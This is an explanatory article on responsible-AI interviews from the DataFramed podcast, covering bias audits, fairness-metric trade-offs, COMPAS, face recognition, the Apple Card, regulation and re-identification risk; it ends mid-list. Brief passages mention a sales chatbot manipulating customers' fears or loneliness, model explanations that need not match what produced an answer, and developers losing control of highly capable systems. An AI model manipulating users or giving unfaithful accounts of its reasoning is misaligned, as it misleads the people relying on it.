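# Richie Cotton's DataFramed interviews on responsible AI and AI ethics in business

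## The podcast, its host and his guests

DataFramed is a podcast about data and artificial intelligence (AI) from DataCamp, which sells online courses in data science and AI. Richie Cotton and Adel Nehme have both hosted it. In several episodes between 2023 and 2026, Cotton asked consultants, software executives, campaigners and a security expert how an organization that builds or buys AI can avoid wronging people with it. His guests' advice changed as the technology moved from models that scored job or loan applicants to chatbots, and then to systems that carry out tasks on their own.

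Cotton studied mathematics at the universities of Warwick and York and is a data scientist by training. He works at DataCamp as a "data evangelist", a job that combines teaching and promotion. Turchin (2024), in *Richie Cotton, Data Scientist & Co-host of the DataFramed podcast*, reported that over 2,500 companies had used DataCamp to train their data staff, among them four in five of the Fortune 100. That figure counts any company with a trained team, so it measures DataCamp's reach and is little evidence of how much anyone learned.

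The show is for people who work with data and their managers, and it treats ethics as part of their jobs. The notes to DataFramed's *Governing Pandora's Box* (2026), for instance, describe managing AI risk as mainly a matter of coordination, with shared metrics, incentives for responsible delivery, ethics specialists inside the teams, and a group that can respond quickly to new risks. Responsible AI is still a small part of the output. The January 2024 episode on trust was number 173 and the 2 February 2026 episode on AI risk was number 344, so the show released more than one episode a week between them, most on other subjects.

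Nehme also interviewed guests about responsible AI and AI ethics, and his interviews are easy to confuse with Cotton's. He spoke to Maria Luciana Axente, known for her work on AI ethics and policy at the accounting firm PwC; Beena Ammanath, who led the AI institute at Deloitte, a competitor of PwC; and Uthman Ali, who worked on responsible AI at the oil company BP.

### The vocabulary

Guests use the main terms loosely, sometimes choosing one where another would fit better. *Responsible AI* means the practices by which an organization tries to build, buy and use AI without wronging people or breaking the law. *AI governance* is narrower. It means the roles, rules, reviews and controls that determine which AI uses the organization allows, and on what conditions. Even extensive governance doesn't guarantee that a company will behave well, because its committees can approve the wrong things.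 A company with hardly any governance can also behave well for a while if the right people happen to be making the decisions.

*Generative AI* produces text, images or other content and can be put to many uses. A model that predicts which customers will miss a payment does one task, and a company can test it for that task. A chatbot built on a language model will attempt almost any request, so it is much harder to list in advance what could go wrong. An *AI agent* can also choose and carry out steps using tools and data. If it has access to the payment system, it can pay a customer the wrong refund, as well as misstate the refund policy as a chatbot might.

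### Who the guests are

Most of the people Cotton interviewed on the subject make a living from it, and several sell the remedy they recommend.

| Date | Guest | Job | What the guest sells or campaigns for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Reid Blackman | Founder of the consultancy Virtue | Advice on AI ethics |
| October 2023 | Joy Buolamwini | Researcher, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League | Campaigns against biased and harmful AI |
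| January 2024 | Alexandra Ebert | Chief Trust Officer, MOSTLY AI | Software that generates synthetic data |
| 2024 | Bruce Schneier | Security technologist and author | Argues for government regulation of AI |
| December 2025 | Blake Brannon | Executive at OneTrust | Privacy and AI governance software |
| February 2026 | Andrea Bonime-Blanc | Founder and CEO, GEC Risk Advisory | Advice on governance, risk and ethics |
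| March 2026 | Stijn Christiaens | Co-founder and Chief Data Citizen, Collibra | Data governance software |

Ebert has ties to both the technology she recommends and the host's employer. She recommends synthetic data as a way to protect privacy, and her employer sells it. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that share the statistical patterns of a real dataset. She also chairs an expert group on synthetic data at the IEEE, the engineering association. DataFramed's *Building Trustworthy AI with Alexandra Ebert, Chief Trust Officer at MOSTLY AI* openly mentions, as a point in her favor, that she had a course coming out with DataCamp, the host's employer.

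Christiaens's commercial interest is less direct. In The Rock Bottom Data Feed's *More Fuss About Stijn Christiaens* (2026), an interview on another podcast that same month, he argued that a company's data includes far more than its transactions. He also counted user interactions, system logs, outside datasets and the new data that redesigned products create. This description of a modern company is hard to dispute, and it also gives a data governance vendor more data to offer to govern. Brannon's argument that companies should automate much of their AI oversight likewise fits what OneTrust sells.

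The two advisers have a slightly different incentive. They sell their time, so they gain when a problem seems to need judgment that the client lacks. Bonime-Blanc's firm advises businesses, charities and governments on strategy, governance, risk, environmental and social policy, ethics, technology and cybersecurity, according to UN Global Compact. She was previously a senior executive at companies including the media group Bertelsmann. Buolamwini and Schneier have books to sell and causes to advance, but neither needs the listener's company to buy a governance product.

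Guests with a commercial interest can still be right. People who have spent years watching AI projects fail are likely to end up selling help with such projects, and a show that excluded them would lose much of the available experience. But listeners can use a guest's commercial interest to decide which claims to question. For example, a synthetic data vendor may accurately describe the dangers of using real customer records but give an incomplete comparison of synthetic data with other remedies.

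### How Cotton interviews

Cotton seldom contests a guest's claims. Early in a conversation he tends to ask for a story about AI going wrong. He then restates the guest's answer in plainer words and soon asks what a listener should do about it, including whom to involve, what to check and where to start.

This helps his audience because guests who arrive with a framework have to apply it to an actual case and turn abstract talk about "trust" or "fairness" into tasks. But a failure story shows only that something can happen. It doesn't show how often it happens or whether the guest's remedy would have prevented it. A more combative interviewer would ask about both more often, so the lack of a challenge on DataFramed does not show that a statement is sound.

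The transcripts on DataCamp's episode pages contain wrong speaker labels, missing digits and misheard names. Cotton paraphrases often, so a wrong label can present his paraphrase as the guest's assertion, or the other way round. A missing digit can change a statistic by a factor of ten in a sentence that still reads normally. For any number, the original study or court case is a safer source than the transcript.

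Cotton's own opinions are harder to find than his guests'. In March 2024 he was a guest on Dan Turchin's podcast, "AI and the Future of Work", where the two discussed what responsibility data scientists bear for bias, transparency and privacy. Turchin does not say in his summary of the episode what position Cotton took on these issues. According to the summary, Cotton stressed that powerful data tools were becoming accessible to more people. He also cited predictions that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work, might arrive in the 2030s. Neither remark is enough to establish his philosophy of AI ethics, and the forecast was one he cited rather than made. His point about access does fit his employer's work teaching beginners, since people who can build things with AI without specialist training also need to learn about its risks.

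### What belongs on a company's list of risks

Blackman's September 2023 interview is a good place to start because he tried to separate the risks a company should worry about from those it could leave to others. He is a former philosophy professor who has advised Amazon, the FBI and the Canadian government.

He named discrimination, privacy violations and black boxes as problems with AI before generative AI. All three stem from how machine learning works. A model learns patterns from past examples, so if past decisions were unfair, the model can reproduce the unfairness, and Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is the standard example. Learning also takes a lot of data, often about people, which gives a company a reason to collect more than it should and to use it in ways those people never expected. The resulting model may also be a "black box", meaning that it combines so many variables that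 nobody can explain how it got from the input to the output. The lack of an explanation matters far more to somebody who has lost a loan or a job than to somebody who was recommended a film.

Generative AI kept those problems and, on Blackman's account, brought others:

- **Manipulation.** A chatbot holds a conversation and can adapt to the person in it. A company that tells one to maximize sales may end up with a system that presses on customers' fears or loneliness, even if nobody asked for that.
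- **Intellectual property.** Models learn from other people's writing and pictures, and may produce something too close to them. Employees can also give away their own company's secrets by pasting them into an outside service.
- **False outputs.** A language model can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one, so the reader gets no warning from the style.
- **The appearance of reasoning.** Ask a model why it recommended something and it will produce reasons. They may be good reasons without being an account of what led to the recommendation.

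The last of these has changed most since 2023. People commonly argued then that language models only predict the next word and so do not reason at all. That claim is much less plausible now that newer models work through long problems before they answer and solve very difficult ones. A narrower concern remains that a persuasive explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. A bank that relies on a model's explanation for refusing a loan still needs other evidence that the explanation is accurate.

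Blackman left human extinction, mass unemployment and disinformation off the list for most companies because they are not relevant, not necessarily because they are unimportant. He thought a company's risk list should contain the harms that its own use of AI might cause and that its own staff can do something about. An insurer with a claims chatbot has no real influence over whether AI ends civilization, and an ethics committee that spends its meetings on that question will have less time for the claims. But disinformation plainly belongs on a social network's list, and extinction belongs on the list of a laboratory building the most capable models.

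This is sensible advice for a committee with limited time, though the line between company and societal issues is less clear for jobs than for extinction. No single employer causes mass unemployment, but each one decides whether to replace its own staff with AI, how much notice to give them and whether to retrain them. Those are ethical decisions about AI within a company's control, and listing job loss as a "society" issue can make them easy to skip.

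Blackman has since focused more on specific harms. On Unscripted with Jeff Pedowitz (*Unscripted with Reid Blackman*, 2026), he presented an approach that starts with identifying the "nightmares" for a given AI agent, then works out the training and resources needed to avoid them. This suits agents because what an agent can do wrong depends heavily on its tools. But the approach focuses on one deployment at a time, so people using it could easily miss a danger that arises from the whole industry's progress.

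Cotton later interviewed the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo, who wrote *Building a God* (2025), about that larger danger. They discussed existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The worry is that developers might be unable to control systems more capable than people. A company's usual remedies, such as checking a hiring model for bias or limiting what a chatbot may say, do little against this risk. The most important decisions fall to governments and the few firms that train the most powerful systems.

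Blackman and DiCarlo could both be right, since Blackman is advising ordinary companies and DiCarlo is concerned with the future of the species. They might disagree about how much responsibility customers bear. Businesses that buy AI help pay for the next, stronger generation of it. If that makes them partly responsible for where the technology goes, then extinction is partly their problem, even for the insurer. If each buyer's share is too small to count, Blackman's shorter list stands. Cotton interviewed the two men separately, so neither had to respond to the other.

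## Bias and fairness

Amazon began building software to rank job applicants in 2014 and later gave up on it. Blackman, one of Cotton's guests, called the project a success because Amazon looked for bias, found it and stopped. When Cotton put that view to Ebert, another guest, she disagreed. She thought the project was a waste that Amazon could have avoided by thinking about the problem earlier.

The Reuters story *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five unnamed people who knew the project. An Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. They trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models gave little weight to skills that most applicants shared, such as knowing a programming language, and favored verbs more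 common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

The dates fit poorly with Blackman's account. Amazon knew about the problem by 2015 and disbanded the team by the start of 2017, so it took at least a year to stop. In between, it edited the programs to ignore the offending terms, but that didn't guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate against women in other ways. Bias also wasn't the only reason for stopping. The models often recommended unqualified people, and Dastin's sources described the results as almost random, so dropping the tool doesn't show that Amazon would have dropped a biased one that worked.

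People outside Amazon also cannot tell whether the company caught the bias before any woman missed an interview because of it. According to the sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Ebert has the better argument about the start of the project, since anyone could have counted the men in the résumé pile in 2014. But "waste" is a little strong, because Amazon kept a much reduced version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity. Blackman is right about what a company should do once it has a tool it can't fix.

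### Where bias comes from

Blackman told Cotton that no dataset is biased in itself. His example was data from a Swedish village, which might work well for a system that only the village uses but badly for one that a large, mixed city uses. On this view, a company should look for *discriminatory output*, meaning a pattern of results that wrongly disadvantages a group in the setting where the system is used. Amazon's résumés fit this view. They were an accurate record of who had applied, and the problem arose when the team treated them as a guide to who would make a good engineer.

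He also pointed out that a company can change who loses out without editing the data or retraining the model. A credit model gives each applicant a score, and the bank picks the threshold for approval. In an invented example, a bank scores 100 people from each of two groups. The first group's scores are widely spread, while the second group's are clustered in the middle. With a threshold of 700, the bank approves more people from the first group (40 versus 20), but with a threshold of 600, it approves more from the second (75 versus 60).

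Buolamwini's explanation starts with how people collect data. Researchers often use a convenience sample, the data that is easiest to get, which for faces tends to be photographs of famous people. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) noted that one widely used set of celebrity faces was an estimated 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. Buolamwini calls such patterns "power shadows" because the people missing from the data are often those society already excludes from powerful and visible positions.

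The idea of power shadows is mostly compatible with Blackman's Swedish village example, but it would also explain why systems keep failing the same people, which his example leaves out. If the gaps in datasets were random, each system would fail a different group, and the failures might roughly even out over a lifetime.

She and Blackman agree more on what she calls "context collapse", when people move a system built for one use or population to another. In *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, an interview with Syed, she described a Canadian startup that wanted to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from people's voices. It trained its system on native English-speaking Canadians. When the company tested the system on native French speakers, it misclassified some of them as having the disease. The company set a good example by testing the system before relying on it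 in the new group.

### Gender Shades and face recognition since

Buolamwini came to the subject in 2015, when face-detection software didn't register her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. The study that followed tested commercial products that label a face as male or female. This is an easier task than *face recognition*, which tries to identify the person.

Existing test sets of faces had few dark-skinned women, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had high shares of women in parliament, and the African and Nordic populations gave a wide range of skin color. A dermatologist made the final skin-type judgments on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess skin cancer risk. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter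 and IV to VI as darker.

In April and May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese computer vision company. The error rates were:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent, which might have satisfied a buyer who didn't ask for results by subgroup. Breaking the results down by skin type alone would also have missed the large gap between darker-skinned men and women. Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, but it got more than a third of darker-skinned women wrong.

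Picture quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap, even if the African parliaments published worse photographs. The researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose pictures were consistent and whose members had the widest range of skin types, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker women. Buolamwini and Gebru allowed, though, that skin color might be a proxy for face shape or for styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

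*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's gap between its best and worst group shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, while IBM still had a gap of 16.7. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, a smaller firm, which the first audit had not named. Amazon misclassified 31.4 percent of darker women and Kairos 22.5 percent. The difference suggests that public embarrassment works, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

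Those products are now outdated, and their error rates are a poor guide to what a company can buy today. But differences between groups persist. Police across the United Kingdom search about 19 million custody photographs with face recognition software from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for the government. When the right person was in the database, the software found them in over 99 percent of searches at the setting police used, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

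The laboratory also measured how often a search for somebody who was not in the database returned a match, and these errors were much less even across demographic groups. At a lower setting, they occurred in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people, according to figures quoted by the AI Incident Database. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. The Home Office understated the problem when it described it as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

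The British case also illustrates Blackman's point about thresholds. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported from internal documents that police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the score a face needed to count as a match. This greatly reduced the bias without any retraining, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the police leaders reversed the change the next month. Some of the lost matches must have been false, so the drop overstates what the police gave up.

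A better product may make the choice easier. The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. The same laboratory separately tested a live system in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* and found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three thresholds where it compared them. Results for one threshold or product don't necessarily apply to another.

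### Why fairness metrics conflict

A *fairness metric* is a formula that compares a model's results or errors across groups. Blackman told Cotton that a company often can't satisfy all of the many fairness metrics at once. He was right, but the example he improvised, equal true positive rates versus equal false negative rates, doesn't show this. Among people with some property, the true positive rate is the share the model correctly flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses. The two rates always add up to one, so a company that equalizes one across groups also equalizes the other.

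The real conflict involves three other quantities and the *base rate*, the share of a group that truly has the property. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set it out in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who truly have the property.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
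- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the property whom the model flags anyway.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms. If p is the share of a group that has the property, the model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the share it flags wrongly, and dividing the result by 1 − p, the share without the property, gives the false positive rate.

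For example, a lender might use a model to predict who will miss loan payments in two groups of 100 borrowers. In the first group 50 will miss payments, and in the second 20 will. In both groups, 80 percent of the borrowers the model flags will miss payments (its positive predictive value, or PPV), and the model fails to flag 20 percent of those who will miss payments (its false negative rate, or FNR).

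| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will miss payments | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Will pay on time | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A reliable borrower in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. This results from the groups' different base rates, not from the bank treating them differently.

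The bank could lower the first group's false positive rate to 5 percent, but only by changing that group's PPV or FNR. If it kept the PPV at 80 percent, the model would have to miss 80 percent of the group's bad loans instead of 20 percent. If it kept the FNR at 20 percent, the PPV would have to rise to about 94 percent. A flag would then be stronger evidence against a borrower from the first group than against one from the second, and a loan officer who noticed would have a reason to treat the two borrowers differently.

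Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three fairness conditions for models that give probabilities. First, in each group, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent score should have the property being predicted, and likewise for other scores. Second, people who have the property should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who don't have it should also get the same average score in both groups. A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

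The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts, so a company can't avoid the conflict by having managers decide instead of a model. Someone, preferably a mixed team, has to choose which metric matters most. The choice depends on whom each kind of mistake harms. A wrongful flag is much less serious if it leads to a free call from a debt adviser than if it leads to a refusal.

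### What ProPublica found about COMPAS

The best-known dispute over fairness metrics concerns COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Blackman and Ebert both cited a 2016 study of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica. The data came from Broward County, Florida, where officials used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives error rates for defendants over two years, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The base rates below are Chouldechova's, from the same data.

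| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those who did reoffend (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a higher-risk label (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, used the last row to reply that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups. Both had correct figures. Given the base rates and roughly equal PPVs, the rates of the two kinds of error could not both be equal across the groups.

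The equation also shows how much of the gap comes from the base rates. If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with their PPV and FNR unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 38 percent instead of 23. Base rates therefore explain most of the gap with the 45 percent rate for Black defendants, but not all of it, and explaining the gap doesn't make the remaining burden acceptable to someone jailed because of a wrong prediction.

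ProPublica's study supports Blackman and Ebert if they mean that the errors fell unequally. COMPAS also illustrates Blackman's point about conflicting metrics much better than his invented example. But the study does not establish that the label was less reliable for Black defendants. "Twice as likely" refers to wrongful labels among people who did not reoffend, not among all Black defendants. ProPublica also found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score after it controlled for prior crimes, later offending, age and gender. It did not control for education or income, so the figure does not compare people who were alike in those respects.

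A deeper problem is that both sides used data in which "reoffended" means that police arrested the person again. Chouldechova pointed out that, in the statistics she had, American police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often than from another, the base rates are wrong, and so is every metric that depends on them. Ebert's employer offers synthetic data as one way to reduce bias, but generating more balanced records can't show who committed the crimes that police never solved.

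### When accuracy is not enough

Buolamwini thinks that people can spend too long on error rates. She points to people whom police arrested after face recognition software misidentified them. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters. Three years later they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. She spent 11 hours in detention, even though surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Buolamwini also named Michael Oliver, Nijeer Parks and Randal Reid to Syed. The Federation counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by March 2026, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many searches the police ran.

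Woodruff's arrest was a human failure as well as a software error, since an officer could have compared her with the footage. The Home Office relies on this kind of check, saying that trained staff review every match. Buolamwini calls people who come in at the last minute to check a machine's decision "tokenistic at best". Her examples support some of that skepticism, but they can't show how many bad matches careful reviewers rejected.

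These arrests are evidence against inaccurate face recognition. Buolamwini also argues that even without any racial, gender or age bias, "these systems by construction are extremely dangerous". A government that can reliably identify every face at a protest has more power over the protesters than one whose software makes mistakes. She also worries about weapons that choose targets by face. Better accuracy would have prevented Woodruff's arrest, but it makes these other dangers worse. But accurate recognition also helps police find missing people and identify the dead, so the case against building it has to depend on how it is used and who controls it.

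When fairness metrics conflict, Blackman argues, a company may never find the one fair option, but it can rule out the clearly unacceptable ones. This partly addresses Buolamwini's concern, provided that building nothing is among the options. Amazon eventually chose that option. A team that starts by comparing the error rates of three face recognition products has already skipped her question of whether to use the technology at all.

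Blackman's rule works less well where people disagree about what is clearly unacceptable. British police leaders knew that their facial recognition setting produced more false matches for women and Black people, but they went back to it because the alternative gave them fewer leads. Buolamwini urges travelers to refuse face scans at airports, partly because she thinks routine scanning gets people used to surveillance, while an airport manager may see the scans as a way to shorten queues. The rule can't settle that disagreement, which is about whether the scans belong on the list of things to rule out.

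## Transparency, privacy and trust

Travelers can refuse a face scan only if they know about it and know they may refuse. Cotton's guests agree that companies should be more open about their AI, but they mean different things by openness and disagree about how much a company may do without being open.

Blackman uses two imaginary companies to distinguish explainability, which depends on what people are able to know about a model, from transparency, which depends on what the company chooses to tell. The first company openly admits that it uses a black box, so it is transparent even though it can't explain its model's outputs. The second fully understands its model but keeps the workings secret, so its model is explainable but the company isn't transparent.

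Unlike Blackman, Ebert uses "transparency" for a description of the whole system and "explainability" for the reasons behind one decision. A bank could publish a full description of its credit model without telling a rejected applicant what counted against her. If the bank's engineers knew the reasons and the bank didn't disclose them, Blackman would call the model explainable, but the applicant would still lack the explanation Ebert has in mind.

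### When a black box is acceptable

Blackman doesn't think every model has to be explainable. In cancer diagnosis, for example, he argues that a doctor may use a black box if it is more accurate and the patient consents. To use invented numbers, if a black box missed 5 percent of cancers and an explainable model missed 10 percent, the explainable model would miss 50 more cases among 1,000 patients with cancer. Most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate diagnosis, even if no one could explain it.

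This only works if the model is more accurate for that particular patient, and an explanation can help reveal when it isn't. If doctors could see that the Canadian Alzheimer's detector was reacting to a French accent, they would know to ignore its result. Testing can also reveal this kind of problem, as it did in that case, so a hospital that gives up explanations needs to test more, on its own patients, and again whenever its patients or scanners change. Consent is also weaker if the patient is frightened and has no other hospital to go to.

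Blackman makes an exception for criminal justice, where the fairness of the procedure matters as well as the result. A defendant should be able to hear the case against him and answer it. He can't do so if the judge relies on a score that nobody can explain, even if the score is right. A more accurate version of COMPAS, the reoffending score, would not fix this. The defendant also can't refuse to be scored, whereas a patient can refuse a scan.

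Buolamwini wants people judged by an AI system to have notice that it is in use, a chance to consent, a way to contest its decisions, and redress if it harms them. Blackman's cancer example relies mostly on consent, but a patient who agreed to the black box and got a wrong diagnosis would still need a way to contest it and get redress. Contesting a decision is also very hard without knowing the reasons for it. Buolamwini's requirements therefore allow fewer uses of black boxes than Blackman's argument does, at least where a second test can't show whether the system was right.

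She also argues for *datasheets* and *model cards*. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records who collected it and how, who it covers, and what uses it suits. A model card describes a trained model and should include its intended uses and its error rates for different groups. Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author on the face study, helped develop both. If Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had published their error rates for darker-skinned women in 2017, buyers could have learned of the problem without an outside audit.

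These documents are most useful to buyers and auditors. They provide transparency in Ebert's sense, so even a good model card won't show a rejected applicant why the model rejected her. The company that built the model usually writes the card, and can leave out a test it expects the model to fail.

### What happened with the Apple Card

Ebert's example of AI damaging trust was the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched with the bank Goldman Sachs in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple said he had also received much better terms than his wife. Customer service couldn't explain the difference to the entrepreneur, who blamed a sexist black box.

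The New York State Department of Financial Services did not find that the Apple Card discriminated against applicants, though people often cite it as a proven case. According to the department's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), investigators analyzed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They found no evidence of a violation, either through intentional discrimination or through *disparate impact*, where a rule that looks neutral produces unequal results for a protected group. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

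The bank could also explain its decisions. When the regulator asked about the people who had complained to it, the bank identified the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories. For example, one spouse might be named on the mortgage while the other had only one credit card.

The bank behind the Apple Card was a real example of Blackman's secretive company. It had reasons for its decisions but didn't give them to customers. American law required lenders to explain refusals but not low limits. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped soon after the complaints became public. The New York State Department of Financial Services thought a better appeals policy would have given customers "a greater sense of fair treatment", and it blamed some of the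 trouble on pressure to launch by a set date.

The finding is limited because comparing men and women with the same credit characteristics can't detect unfairness in the characteristics themselves. The regulator acknowledged that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, and that a lawful credit score can perpetuate its effects.

Apple and Goldman Sachs later paid penalties over the card for a different problem, their handling of disputed charges. Fortune's *Apple and Goldman Sachs fined 89 million over Apple Card missteps* (2024) describes failures that left customers waiting for refunds and wrongly lowered some customers' credit scores. The federal consumer finance agency said both companies had launched the card despite warnings that the disputes system wasn't ready.

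### Trust and regulation

Ebert told Cotton that people trust AI both too much and too little. The Detroit police trusted a face match too much when they arrested Porcha Woodruff. A doctor who ignores a reliable warning from a diagnostic tool trusts it too little. If Ebert is right, a company should help people tell when its AI is reliable rather than simply try to make them trust it more. This will sometimes mean discouraging them from using it.

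She also claims that regulation can raise adoption. It could do this because a bank's lawyers can approve a project more easily once they know the rules, and because customers who can't inspect a model may accept it if they know someone else has. But compliance costs money, and a small company may decide that a project is no longer worth it.

The EU's AI Act sets heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job applicants. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for such systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

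Many European companies had lobbied for a delay. Perhaps they expected the duties to cost more than the added trust would earn, though some may only have wanted to see the overdue technical standards first. Either way, a company that had prepared for 2026 got less certainty than Ebert assumes.

Schneier, whom Cotton interviewed in 2024 for the episode *Trust and Regulation in AI*, gives regulation a larger role. In his talk *AI, Security, and Trust*, Schneier (2025) divides trust in AI into two parts. People have to trust that the companies behind a system won't manipulate it or use people's information against them. They also have to trust that no third party has hacked it. He considers the first a policy matter and the second a technological one, and thinks both need government regulation.

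Schneier's reason is a distinction from his essay *AI and Trust* (2023). *Interpersonal trust* comes from knowing someone's character. *Social trust* lets people rely on strangers because laws and penalties make their behavior predictable. For instance, passengers board a plane without meeting the pilot. Schneier worries that people will place interpersonal trust in a chatbot that talks like a friend, even though it is a service run by a company with its own interests.

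The essay calls for laws requiring companies to disclose when they are using AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. It also calls for safety laws and penalties large enough to change behavior. Schneier wants the rules to bind the companies, since software can't be held responsible. He also favors "data fiduciaries", organizations legally required to use people's data in those people's interest, just as a doctor has to act in a patient's interest.

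Unlike Ebert's argument, Schneier's would hold even if regulation reduced adoption, because he wants the rules in order to protect people. He is also more convincing about the limits of openness. A company that honestly disclosed that its sales chatbot looks for signs of loneliness would be as transparent as Blackman's first company, but nobody should trust it.

### How a few purchases identify a person

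Schneier's worry about companies using people's information against them would matter less if companies could anonymize it. Ebert told Cotton that three card transactions are enough to identify more than 80 percent of people. She didn't name a study, but the likely source is *Unique in the shopping mall* by de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015). Citi's *Investing in MOSTLY AI, a Synthetic Data Privacy Company*, which explains why the bank invested in Ebert's employer, cites a matching result of 90 percent from four pieces of information.

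The researchers had three months of card records for 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops in one unnamed country. The records contained no names or account numbers, only a random label for each customer and the shop, day and price of each purchase. The researchers picked a few of a customer's purchases at random and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same ones. In their example, a man called Scott went to a certain bakery on September 23 and a certain restaurant on September 24. If only one record contains both visits, it must be Scott's, and it also reveals everything else he bought.

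The table combines their results with some that MIT News' *Privacy challenges* reported from the same study.

| What somebody knows about each purchase | Number of purchases | Share of people singled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shop and day | 2 | Over 40% |
| Shop and day | 4 | 90% |
| Shop, day and rough price | 3 | 94% |
| One of 350 nearby shops, a 15-day period and rough price | 4 | Under 15% |
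| One of 350 nearby shops, a 15-day period and rough price | 10 | Over 80% |

Ebert's figure is therefore believable for three purchases without prices, but too low if the person searching also has a rough idea of the prices. The last two rows show that when companies blur the data to protect customers, knowing about a few more purchases undoes most of the benefit. Women were somewhat easier to single out than men, and people with high incomes were easier to single out than people with low incomes.

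But "identify" is too strong, because the study measured how many people were unique in the dataset and didn't name anyone. IAPP's *On re-identification not really unique in the shopping mall*, published by an association of privacy professionals, objected that the 1.1 million people were probably only about 5 percent of the country's adults. If every adult had exactly one double with the same four purchases, nobody in the country would be unique. But each person in a 5 percent sample would have only a 5 percent chance of their double being in it too, so about 95 percent of the sample would look unique.

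The objection is statistically correct, but the privacy risk is still greater than it implies. In the imagined country, someone who found a single match for Scott would correctly identify him half the time. If they already knew he was in the data, perhaps because they knew his bank, his double outside the sample wouldn't protect him at all.

### Can synthetic data solve the problem?

Ebert's remedy is synthetic data, which her employer sells. A company can make it in four steps:

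1. It takes a table of real records, for example bank customers with their ages, incomes and purchases, and sets some of them aside for testing.
2. It trains a generative model on the rest. The model learns how common each value is and how the values depend on one another, such as how income varies with age.
3. The model produces new records. It might draw an age of 42, then an income that is plausible at 42, then purchases that fit both.
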